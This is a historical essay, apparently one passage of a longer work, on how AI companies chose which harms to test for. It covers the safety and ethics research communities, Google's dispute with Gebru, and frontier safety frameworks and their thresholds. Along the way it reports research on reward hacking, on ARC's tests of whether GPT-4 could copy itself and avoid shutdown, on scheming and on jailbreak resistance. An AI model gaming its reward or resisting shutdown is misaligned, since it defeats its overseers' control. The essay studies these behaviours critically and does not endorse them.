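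The safety reviews failed because of what Vaughan calls structural secrecy, in which problems can stay hidden without anyone concealing them. NASA held a four-level review before each launch, in which participants were supposed to challenge one another's findings. But senior reviewers relied on analysis from the engineers closest to the joint, so once those engineers had decided that the erosion was acceptable, reviewers at each level tended to accept their judgement. NASA's internal safety staff depended on the agency for their funding and authority, and could not run their own tests.

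In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, after a piece of foam struck it during launch. Foam had broken off on earlier flights, and NASA had come to accept that too. The official investigators found the same organisational causes as in 1986. Their finding supports Vaughan's theory, but it is not independent confirmation because she worked on their staff.

A bigger weakness is that both cases were studied because a disaster had happened. Engineers who run complicated machines routinely accept small anomalies, often correctly. To find out how dangerous the habit is, a researcher would also have to study anomalies that organisations accepted without any harm. Vaughan's account is most useful as a guide to checking the records for whether the standard changed and whether anyone had good evidence for changing it.

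The two failures have different remedies. War planners needed to measure fire. NASA had plenty of O-ring measurements, but it needed to set a limit in advance and have someone outside the project with the power to enforce it.

### Categories, proof and research that nobody pays for

In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star studied how classifications affect what people notice. One of their main examples was the International Classification of Diseases, which officials use to record causes of death. Every practical list needs a residual category, such as "other", for cases its makers did not plan for.

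Such a list can hide a new epidemic, as AIDS shows. American doctors first reported the disease in 1981, but US death statistics had no separate code for it until 1987, so coders had to file earlier deaths under existing headings, such as a general one for immune deficiency. Someone who read only the standard tables could have missed the epidemic, but health officials knew about it because they were counting cases through a separate reporting system. Keeping a second, different list therefore makes a poor one less dangerous.

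Even when a harm has a name and a test, people may disagree about how much proof is enough. Sheila Jasanoff's *The Fifth Branch* (1990) examined regulatory science, the research that supports official decisions. Regulators often have to act before the evidence is complete, and people who would lose from a decision have good reason to attack the research behind it. Jasanoff argued that science alone cannot settle the standard of proof, because the standard depends partly on the decision.

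One case in the book is Alar, a chemical that growers used on apples. In 1985 the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed to ban it on food, after studies had found tumours in mice. The studies had been good enough for scientific journals, but the agency's scientific advisers judged them too weak to justify a ban, so the agency kept Alar on the market and asked the manufacturer for new tests. In 1989 early results again pointed to tumours. After a public outcry, the manufacturer stopped selling Alar for use on food.

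In *Undone Science* (2010), Scott Frickel and colleagues defined undone science as research that affected people want but that is left unfunded or ignored. In one of their cases, people living near industrial plants used cheap, bucket-based devices to sample the air when the pollution seemed worst. Each sample covered a few minutes, while official limits applied to averages over much longer periods. Regulators could therefore dismiss the samples, even though the residents wanted to know what short bursts of pollution did to their health.

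No organisation can study everything, so an unanswered question is not in itself evidence of bias. Frickel and colleagues' argument is stronger where the unanswered questions mostly come from people with little money or influence.

### What to look for in a company that tests its own products

These five ideas lead to different predictions about a company that tests its own products. The table also gives evidence that would count against each one.

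| Idea | What one would expect to see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational frames | Precise tests for harms that suit the skills of the early staff. Staff call other harms unmeasurable but spend little on trying to measure them. | The company quickly adopts a good outside test for an unfamiliar harm. |
| Normalization of deviance | Regular scores for a known problem. Staff compare each product with the last one, and the acceptable level drifts. | The company keeps to a limit it set in advance, even when that delays a release. |
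| Residual categories | Complaints about a new harm pile up under "other" or are scattered across several headings. A test appears only after the harm gets its own heading. | Staff spot the pattern and build a test before the official list changes. |
| Regulatory science | Staff demand stronger proof when a result could stop a sale than when it is only for information. | The company applies the same standard of proof whatever the result would cost it. |
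| Undone science | Users or other affected people keep asking for a test that the company could afford, and it doesn't fund one. | The company pays for the test even though the people asking have little influence. |

A single missing test could fit several rows. Suppose a chatbot company has no test for whether its product encourages lonely users to drop their friends. The staff may lack the right skills, complaints may be scattered across several categories, or the company may be ignoring people who have asked for a test. Dates can help separate these explanations. If the company had no name for the problem until last month, its categories are a plausible cause. If staff named it three years ago and outsiders published a workable test soon afterwards, the categories explain much less, and it would be useful to know who asked for the test and who turned it down.

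Normalization of deviance leaves different evidence, which is visible only across a series of old scores. If an AI company reports only how a new model compares with the previous one, this drift is hard to see. Five models could each be slightly worse than the last, with every decline looking too small to matter. To spot the change, a reader would need the first model's result on the same test and the limit the company had set at the time.

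## 2016 to 2021: two research communities and two lists of AI harms

Between 2016 and 2021, two groups of researchers drew up different lists of what can go wrong with AI. AI safety researchers were mostly trained in machine learning, and many had read philosophers who argued that a very capable AI might escape human control. AI ethics researchers combined computer science with law, social science and the study of race and gender. Both groups had members at the large technology companies, so when these companies began building large language models, they could have drawn their tests from either list.

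### A cleaning robot and 1,270 faces

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, gave AI safety much of its early technical agenda. The authors, who worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, wrote about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. They described five problems with the help of an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

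- It knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route (negative side effects).
- It shuts its eyes so that it sees no mess (reward hacking).
- It throws away someone's phone because its trainers can't check every decision (scalable oversight).
- It tries out a wet mop on an electrical outlet (safe exploration).
- It takes its office habits to a factory, where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

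*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* treated harm as a gap between what a designer wanted and what the system did. Its evidence was mostly reasoning about what could happen, plus a few odd laboratory results, such as a circuit that was supposed to keep time and instead picked up radio signals from a nearby computer. The paper proposed testing AI systems in small artificial worlds. In one, a program would earn points for moving a block through a room full of vases, and researchers would see whether it learned to avoid the vases without being told. The paper left fairness, privacy and security to other researchers but expressed strong support for their work.

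*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three programs that companies were already selling to guess a person's gender from a photograph. The test used official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. A dermatologist made the final classification of each person's skin type.

| Program | Error rate, everyone | Lighter-skinned men | Darker-skinned women |
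|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.0% | 20.8% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 0.8% | 34.5% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 0.3% | 34.7% |

A company that looked only at the overall rate could have thought its program worked well enough for everyone. Two existing benchmarks would have hidden much of the problem, because about 80% and 86% of the people in them had lighter skin. Poor photographs don't fully explain the errors, because Microsoft's program made mistakes only on darker-skinned women among the South African photographs, which were of consistent quality.

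Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, turned this kind of audit into a reporting format. Most of the team, which included Timnit Gebru, worked at Google. They proposed that developers publish a page or two with each model, giving its intended uses and its results for different groups of people. They compared this to car safety, where testers began using female crash dummies only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries.

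In fairness research, a system could harm people even if it did what its designer intended, and the evidence of harm was an unequal error rate. But the two lists overlapped. When a program fails on dark-skinned faces because it was trained on light-skinned ones, the failure is a case of distributional shift. Amodei and colleagues suggested testing speech recognition on accented speech to see whether the system could detect when it was likely to be wrong. A fairness researcher would have asked which speakers it served badly, and could have used the same recordings to find out.

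Publishing the error rates seems to have changed what companies did. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini tested the three programs again and found that errors on darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group. Five companies is a small sample, but the quick improvement suggests that technical difficulty had not been the main obstacle for the first three.

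### Checking the accident list against real failures

Raji also co-wrote a critique of the 2016 list. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024), a workshop paper written around 2020, compared three of the list's five problems with real cases.

An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had failed to identify the woman as she crossed outside a crosswalk, which fits the idea of a technical accident. But the safety driver had been looking at a phone, and managers who could review drivers' behaviour rarely did so. American investigators blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture", a problem that no test of the car's vision would have found.

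Another case was an IBM Watson tool for cancer doctors, on which a Texas hospital had spent $62 million. Privacy law prevented the use of patient records, so the system learned from guidelines and journal articles. It could not adapt when doctors revised lung cancer treatment after a trial with only four lung cancer patients. Raji and Dobbe concluded that researchers should build their categories from real failures and consult the people affected. The Watson case partly supports the original list, though, since Amodei and colleagues had warned about relying on substitutes that are easier to evaluate than the real goal.

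### GPT-3 and DeepMind's 21 risks

OpenAI's GPT-3 was a much larger language model than its predecessors. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020), the paper that introduced it, included several measurements of bias. The researchers gave GPT-3 the start of a sentence about each of 388 occupations, such as "The detective was a", and found that 83% of the occupations were more likely to be followed by a male word than a female one. They also had it write hundreds of continuations about people of different races, then scored the words as positive or negative. "Black" had the lowest score in five of the seven model sizes. Words such as "terrorism" appeared more often with Islam than with other religions.

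"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" also discussed energy use and misuse, and reported that people could tell GPT-3's news articles from human ones only about 52% of the time. The paper described its bias work as preliminary. That work relied mostly on counting words, which a machine learning team can do quickly and without studying any users. None of the scores had a threshold. OpenAI opened the model to selected outside developers two weeks after publishing the paper.

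Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, tried to cover much more. The 23 authors, nearly all at Google's sister company DeepMind, had varied training and drew on AI ethics, AI safety, linguistics, and race and gender studies. They listed 21 risks in six areas:

- discrimination and toxic language
- leaks of private information
- misinformation
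- malicious use
- harms from conversation with a humanlike system
- economic and environmental harm

DeepMind's researchers marked each risk as "observed" or "anticipated", which let them include harms that nobody had yet seen. The fifth area included users relying too much on a chatbot and chatbots exploiting users' trust. These dangers had been named by 2021, so a company that later failed to test for them could not claim that nobody had thought of them.

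The list still left out a main concern of each community. It excluded most harms from training, such as poor working conditions for the people who label data, which ethics researchers had written about. It also excluded risks that depended on superintelligence or on other abilities several years away. Listing a risk also did not mean testing for it. When DeepMind described its own language model, Gopher, that same month, it mainly measured toxic language and bias as social harms.

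Lists like this can stay in use for years. *The AI risk repository* (2024) merged dozens of earlier lists, starting from a later version of DeepMind's, partly because the series was among the most cited. Maribeth Rauh, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, later led the survey that found very few tests for several areas of risk.

### Timnit Gebru's departure from Google

By 2020 Gebru and Margaret Mitchell were leading Google's Ethical AI team. They and others, including the linguist Emily Bender, wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which argued that developers should think harder about the harms of ever-larger language models. These included energy use, biases in datasets too large for anyone to inspect, and fluent text that readers might mistake for a sign of understanding. Google was already using language models in its search engine.

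In November 2020 Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. She asked who had objected and why, and said she would arrange a date to leave if Google would not meet her conditions. She also sent an angry email to an internal group for women and their allies. On 2 December she announced that Google had fired her.

Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, gave the company's account in an email to staff. Dean said the authors had submitted the paper for internal review a day before the deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks. He also said the paper ignored relevant research on making models more efficient and reducing their bias. Google said it had accepted Gebru's resignation, and that it ended her employment early because parts of her email showed behavior inappropriate for a manager.

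Gebru replied that she had not resigned, and that managers had not given her a proper chance to answer the criticism. Colleagues said that nearly half of Google's papers went to internal reviewers with a day's notice or less. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher, said that reviewers had checked his papers for sensitive information but never for the quality of their literature reviews. Later that month, Paresh Dave and Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters reported that Google had added a review for "sensitive topics" that year and had asked authors in at least three cases not to portray its technology negatively.

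Google made two decisions, one about the paper and one about Gebru's employment, and the email complicates only the second. Dean's complaint that the paper left out research may have been fair, but authors can normally fix that by revising. A conference accepted the paper and published it in March 2021. The Reuters report also makes it harder to see the decision about the paper as only about academic quality.

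Even so, Google had not banned research on bias. It had let its staff publish *Model Cards*, and a year after the dispute DeepMind published its list, which cited *Stochastic Parrots*. Google may have found it easier to accept a measurement of one model's flaws than an argument against a whole line of products. This is an inference from a few papers, and Google never published its reviewers' comments.

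### Who could get a concern measured

Three studies looked at the everyday work of people who raised such concerns inside technology firms. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) drew on fieldwork and interviews with 17 people who were responsible for ethics at large companies or had made it a personal mission. Most had strong technical backgrounds, and nearly all said outside pressure was a main reason their jobs existed. They had trouble getting any measure of ethics into annual staff reviews, which rewarded things like revenue, launches and clicks. Engineers were sometimes treated as the best judges of whether a possible harm was realistic, which also left them free to dismiss it. One interviewee said that if colleagues saw an ethics process as a useless roadblock, "people literally won't do it, because they don't have to".

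*Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (Rakova et al., 2021) reports interviews with 26 practitioners at 19 organisations. It found that companies often acted on responsible AI only after bad press or pressure from regulators, and that some employees did this work on top of their official jobs. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali et al., 2023) reports interviews with about 25 technology workers. They struggled to get attention for ethics in companies organised around product launches, and found ethical goals hard to turn into the numbers that managers wanted. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on. Raising a concern was a personal risk, especially for people from marginalised groups.

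All three studies found that an employee was more likely to get a harm measured if the press was already asking about it, a senior manager supported the work, and the result was numerical and didn't delay a launch. The bias tests for GPT-3 fit the last condition well.

But all three studies relied heavily on people who cared about ethics, who may attribute a refusal to indifference when the real reason was money or time. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) found that organisations often abandon AI projects for reasons unrelated to ethics. Successes are also hard to see, because companies rarely discuss products they decided not to launch. None of the studies compared ethics staff with safety staff at the same firm, so they can't show that one group found it easier to get a test approved.

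Metcalf and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that companies don't address biases found by their own researchers until someone challenges them publicly. They cite *Gender Shades* as their example, but that outside audit doesn't show whether Microsoft or IBM already knew about the biases it found.

### The epistemic culture of AI safety

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) turned to the other community in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*. An epistemic culture is the set of practices by which a research community produces and accepts knowledge. Ahmed's team, which presented early results at Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, made a qualitative study of four practices that they thought held the AI safety community together:

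- Career advisers and web forums draw in students and direct them towards jobs in AI safety.
- Forecasters estimate when powerful AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be.
- Researchers turn these worries into technical problems and share their work on the forums.
- Prize competitions pay people to work on questions that the community considers important.

The researchers traced many of the shared ideas to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to its concern with existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term future. They argued that members carried these ideas into technology companies, universities and government. If so, people already working at a company could get it to test for a concern such as deceptive AI without the public scandal that ethics staff often needed to get their own concerns tested.

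The study explains how such a route could work, but it doesn't measure how often anyone used it. It also doesn't examine the ethics community as closely. Ethics researchers have their own conferences, founding papers and funders, so some of these practices may be ordinary features of a young field. One reader on a forum popular with alignment researchers complained that the paper's introduction was hard to read and its main point hard to find, but this was not a response to its argument.

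### How separate are the two communities?

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the divide by looking at who writes papers together. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 83% of the collaborations were within one community. They could link 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher through five or fewer co-authorship steps, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random.

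The paper's most striking finding is only weak evidence that a few people hold the two fields together. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the two camps, but the figure was still 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of this concentration comes from the general shape of the network. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had used keywords from both lists. Co-authorship also doesn't show whether people read or cite one another.

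A bigger problem for anyone interested in AI companies is that the study left out preprints and company reports, where much safety research appears. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field that often publishes on forums and preprint sites because even fast conferences take about three months. Defenders of this practice say speed matters when models change so quickly. They also have reason to distrust universities, where many academics long dismissed worries about advanced AI as fringe. Researchers at non-profits can avoid both academic delays and some of the commercial pressure inside companies.

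Critics reply that a small group of friends, colleagues and funders can mistake agreement for evidence. Some researchers have compared studies of scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, to ape language research in the 1970s, when enthusiastic scientists read too much into what their animals did. Other academics complain that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, rediscover existing methods. Transformer reports that one funder, Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. Transformer also discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

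Safety researchers have also been subject to publication review, despite their close ties to the companies. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. This is one anonymous account, but it resembles the complaints at Google closely enough to suggest that a company may resist an awkward finding from either community.

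The division depends partly on how AI safety is defined. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the field should include any work that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, which would cover bias and privacy as well as loss of control. By that definition, a company that tests only for catastrophes is testing for only some of the harms that AI safety covers.

Leading researchers in the two communities ended up with very different amounts of influence over what companies test. John Schulman had already co-founded OpenAI when he co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, and his co-authors Dario Amodei and Chris Olah co-founded Anthropic in 2021. Google fired Margaret Mitchell in February 2021, after she had searched her emails for evidence about Gebru's treatment. The company said she had moved confidential files out of it. Gebru founded an independent research institute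 that December. When companies later wrote safety frameworks, people from the first community were in charge of some of them, while Mitchell and Gebru, two of the best-known people from the second, were working outside them.

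## 2022 to 2024: dangerous capabilities become grounds for stopping a release

When OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, no large AI company had published rules on which test results would make it hold back a model. By May 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all done so. Their rules covered much the same dangers: help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and models that act without human control. The companies continued to handle bias, privacy and false information through ordinary safety work, without published thresholds.

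### From twelve risks to four

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published in March 2023, drew on the concerns of both the ethics and the safety communities. It listed twelve kinds of risk, including bias, invented facts, privacy, economic effects, overreliance (users trusting the model too much), weapons, cyberattack and "risky emergent behaviors" such as seeking power. A footnote mentioned that sycophancy can get worse as models grow. More than 50 outside experts, in fields from education to nuclear risk, had looked for problems in the model. OpenAI admitted that the way it found these experts probably favoured risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind.

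One group of testers came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose founder, Paul Christiano, had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. ARC connected GPT-4 to a program that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself, then checked whether it could gather resources, copy itself and avoid being shut down. GPT-4 failed at these tasks, but ARC had only early versions of the model and could not train them further for the tests. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would need tests without those limits, and released GPT-4 before anyone had run them.

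OpenAI also asked forecasters how the launch might speed up AI development and encourage companies to cut corners on safety. The forecasters predicted that waiting another six months would reduce this effect. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work and launched without the additional delay.

Two months later, in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) argued that developers should test for abilities that could cause extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths. Very few existing tests did this. The 21 authors included Christiano and staff from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They listed nine dangerous capabilities, including deception, political strategy and acquiring weapons. They chose risks partly by how bad the harm would be and partly by what a test could detect, so they left out "structural" risks, which depend heavily on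 how AI interacts with society and which testing a model reveals less about. Yet their definition of extreme harm included a significant decline in the quality of public debate, which such interactions could easily cause.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) followed in September, with substantial advice from ARC's evaluation team, which later became a separate organisation, METR. The policy covered only catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model directly caused through misuse or its own actions. Anthropic borrowed the idea of numbered safety levels from biological laboratories and put its existing models at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it made catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than search engines and textbooks do, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to surviving on its own.

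Anthropic promised to pause training or delay the release if the safeguards for a level were not ready. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company's statement about the British government's proposals, called this promise perhaps the most notable part of the policy. Anthropic left misinformation, bias, toxicity and privacy to other parts of its safety work. The policy also excluded harm that AI causes indirectly through wider social processes, though Anthropic called this important too.

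OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) came out in December and tracked four categories:

- cybersecurity
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- persuasion
- model autonomy

Each category had four levels, from "low" to "critical", and OpenAI could release a model only if it scored "medium" or below once safeguards were in place. OpenAI described its four categories as the smallest set of "tripwires" that would catch any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. Aleksander Madry, a computer scientist who led the new Preparedness team, told the US Senate that the team was also looking for "unknown unknowns".

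These categories roughly match four of the twelve risks in the GPT-4 card. The framework set no thresholds for the other eight, which included bias, privacy and overreliance. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) described a similar division of labour. The Preparedness team handled catastrophic risks, research teams worked to make models reliable and obedient to human intent, and platform safety teams wrote and enforced the rules for users.

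Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, set "critical capability levels" in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. The company aimed to put it fully into practice by early 2025. Allan Dafoe, who had co-written *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, was one of three people who announced it. Google presented the framework as an addition to its existing responsibility and safety practices, which continued to cover other harms.

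The same people appear repeatedly in this history. Christiano, for example, also advised Anthropic on its tests. This fits the account by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues of how the AI safety community brought its concerns into companies. However, few people in 2023 had tried to build such tests, so any company that wanted one had few advisers to choose from. Governments were also asking for something similar, and Anthropic said it had drawn on British, American and European proposals.

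### From a feared event to a safeguard

A safety framework turns a feared event into a rule in several steps, each of which requires judgement. OpenAI's 2023 rules on biological weapons are an example.

A company worried about an attack that kills thousands of people first has to decide which attackers to consider. A government weapons programme may gain little from a chatbot because it has its own scientists, while a lone attacker may gain a lot but have no laboratory. Anthropic expected the risk to rise first among groups without a government's resources, and left protection against the strongest attackers to higher safety levels.

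The company then describes how capable a model would have to be to make the attack more likely. In OpenAI's framework, a "medium" model gives existing experts meaningfully better help with a known threat. A "high" model gives such help to anyone with basic training, such as an introductory university course in biology, or enables an expert to develop a new threat. People could easily disagree about what counts as "meaningfully" better.

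A company cannot ethically test whether its model helps people make a weapon by asking volunteers to make one, so it needs a proxy. OpenAI suggested giving two groups the same written planning task, one with a search engine and the other with a search engine and the model, then comparing the quality of their answers. This test may exaggerate the danger, because a good plan does not supply the equipment or practical skill needed to carry it out. It may also understate the danger, because a volunteer is likely to give up sooner than a determined attacker.

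Labs must then set a threshold. OpenAI's sample tests had "X%" in place of numbers, and the company called its own risk levels speculative. Even with a numerical threshold, the result may be unclear. Suppose 10 of 50 people succeed with a search engine alone, and 15 of 50 succeed with a search engine and the model. The difference is 10 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to +27, so the model might be no help at all or might more than double the success rate.

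To allow for some of this uncertainty, Anthropic planned to test a model each time its "effective compute", a measure of training that also counts improvements in method, grew fourfold. The tests were meant to give a warning while the model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. A model that passed the warning point just after one test would then still be a factor of 1.5 (6 ÷ 4) below the dangerous level at the next. This works only if dangerous abilities grow predictably with compute.

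Finally, the company must choose safeguards and decide whether they are enough. OpenAI could train a model rated "high" to refuse dangerous requests or limit it to trusted users, then repeat the tests. Anthropic wanted its safeguards to withstand leading experts who spent at least many dozens of hours on each topic trying to get dangerous help from the model. That test is demanding, but millions of users will together have far more time to get around the safeguards.

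OpenAI's board, but not its safety advisers, could reverse the leadership's decision. NASA had lacked both a limit set in advance and an outsider with the power to enforce it. OpenAI's framework set such a limit but gave no outsider that power.

### Why these dangers?

The best argument for giving these dangers special treatment is that some mistakes can't be undone. A company can correct a biased or inaccurate model after release, but it can't reverse a pandemic or take back a stolen model. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) describes the company's preferred method as "iterative deployment", releasing systems and learning from how people use them. This is a poor way to learn about a danger that could cause a catastrophe the first time it occurs.

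These dangers also have a clear threat model, an account of who would cause the harm and how. Testers can break an attack into stages and check how much a model helps with each one. They can also compare the model with a search engine or a human professional. One example OpenAI gives for its "medium" level of cyberattack risk is a model that more than halves the time a skilled operator needs for important tasks. It is much harder to say what an expert would score on a test of overreliance.

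But a clear threat model and a human baseline make a danger easier to measure without making it more serious. Anthropic acknowledged that it had focused on the catastrophes it thought likely to come first and for which it expected to be able to design reasonable tests. A company with limited time has good reason to start there. The American war planners also started with the kind of damage they knew how to calculate, and their mistake was doing so little afterwards to calculate fire damage.

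### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue that AI companies should not be setting these thresholds at all. They compare the frameworks with the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life. He believed that in a democracy, experts should estimate a risk and society's representatives should decide how much of it to accept, whereas AI companies do both.

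Khlaaf and West also object that the frameworks use phrases like "meaningfully improved assistance" instead of numbers for how likely a disaster is and how likely it is allowed to be. They accuse Google DeepMind of misusing the engineering term "safety case". In other industries, a safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets an existing limit, but DeepMind's framework uses safety cases to help set the limit.

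The paper's main subject is military AI, and its argument is strongest there because established standards already exist. A yearly death rate is much harder to calculate for a chatbot that might help a terrorist, because there is no long record of similar attacks. Governments in 2023 also had not agreed on a limit that the companies could have adopted. These are reasonable excuses for provisional thresholds, but not for leaving the final decision to the company that wants to sell the model.

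Starr's work also points to a gap in the frameworks. Starr distinguished societal risk, which concerns events that kill many people at once, from individual risk, one person's chance of being harmed. The companies' definitions of catastrophe mostly fit societal risk. A chatbot that harmed many users, one at a time and in different ways, might never produce an event large enough to count as a catastrophe.

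### Do safety tests measure safety?

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether common safety tests measure anything beyond how capable a model is. If the tests don't, a company can train a bigger model and advertise its higher "safety" score as progress, which the researchers call safetywashing.

The researchers combined 26 chat models' results on 12 ordinary tests, such as mathematics and general knowledge, into one capability score per model. This score was the first principal component, the weighted sum that best captures how the models differ, and it accounted for about 71% of the variation. They scored each safety test so that higher was safer, then calculated how closely the models' ranking on that test matched their ranking by capability. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are in the same order, and −100% means they are in reverse order.

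| Test | What it covers | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Bias in decisions about people | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that get round safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
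| WMDP, cybersecurity | Lack of knowledge useful for cyberattacks | −86.0% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety tests largely tracked capability. The ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%, so a test like ETHICS was hardly distinguishable from them.

Ren and colleagues consider the weapons tests safe from safetywashing, because a model's score falls as it becomes more capable. But this correlation also makes the tests less useful for the safety frameworks. A multiple-choice test of dangerous biology ranks models in nearly the reverse order of their general ability, so a company learns little from it that it couldn't have guessed. Comparing what people can do with and without the model takes longer, but it comes closer to measuring the harm the company fears.

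Scores on the bias tests were only weakly related to capability, and more capable models did worse on sycophancy. A company might leave such harms out of its framework and to ordinary safety work because it expects better models to fix them, but these results give that expectation little support. Ren and colleagues advise researchers to concentrate on problems that will persist as models grow. By that standard, sycophancy deserved more attention in 2024 than common misconceptions did.

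The study's models are now old, and a low correlation doesn't show that a test is good. The paper also offers a cultural explanation for the confusion, which is that people tend to count research as safety work if it comes from a safety team or a famous safety researcher. It says whether a field counts as relevant to safety is often "sociological rather than scientific".

### Computing power and priorities at OpenAI

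Even researchers who worked on catastrophic risks could struggle for resources. In 2023 OpenAI said it planned to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by that June to superalignment, the problem of controlling AI far more capable than people. Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He said that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*).

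Leike also wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. About six people familiar with its work told Fortune that OpenAI had never delivered the 20% it had promised. OpenAI dissolved the team after its two leaders left. That August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at the company, said nearly half the staff who had focused on the long-term risks of superpowerful AI had left.

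Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied publicly to Leike that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. He did not address Leike's complaint about computing power. OpenAI had spread its pledge over four years, so the company still had time to keep it, but the team that was promised the computing power no longer existed.

The accounts come mostly from people who had left the company or wouldn't give their names, but they suggest that a team could share the company's concern about catastrophe and still lose resources to its products. They also distinguish the work of the Preparedness team, which measured dangers, from that of the Superalignment team, which tried to find ways to control future systems. A company can fund the measurements and still neglect the research needed to act on them.

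### What the frameworks require in late 2026

All three companies have since changed their frameworks. OpenAI's second version, from April 2025, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself, and any of the three can hold up a release. OpenAI moved autonomous replication, the ability ARC had tested in GPT-4, to a list of "research categories" for which it was still developing tests. It removed persuasion from the framework and handles it through rules for how its models behave, limits on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

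In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026 with a "comprehensive rewrite", according to its update log, as reproduced by Longterm Wiki. The new policy drops the unconditional promise to pause and requires Anthropic to publish a roadmap of its safety plans and regular reports on the risks of its models.

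Governments have written some of the same risk categories into law, but the companies' own lists have diverged. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own.

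## 2022 to 2025: companies report less on energy use, bias and labour

While AI companies set thresholds for a few catastrophic dangers, developers published less about several social harms when they released new models. Reporting fell most on energy use, which is one of the easier things to measure.

Most of the evidence comes from *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025). Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues scored the reports that companies, universities, non-profits and government bodies published with 186 models. They also scored 248 later sources, mostly from third parties, and interviewed ten people who develop or evaluate models.

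### Seven harms, scored from 0 to 3

The researchers checked each developer's report for coverage of seven harms. A report scored 0 on a harm it did not cover, 1 for a vague remark, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand how the developer got the result. For energy use and financial costs, a report could score 1 by stating which chips the developer had used and for how long, because readers could estimate both from that. Sixteen volunteers did the scoring. When two of them scored the same item separately, they gave the same score 85% of the time.

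| Harm | Example | Developers' reports that scored 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Pay and conditions of data labellers and content moderators | 92% |
| Privacy | Leaks of personal information from training data | 83% |
| Bias | Stereotypes about a group | 67% |
| Unequal performance | Worse answers in some languages | 65% |
| Environmental cost | Power use and carbon emissions | 59% |
| Financial cost | Spending on computing | 54% |
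| Sensitive content | Hate speech | 50% |

Only 15 of the 186 reports (8.06%) mentioned labour. Companies often outsource this labour to badly paid people, some of whom suffer psychological harm from the material they have to screen.

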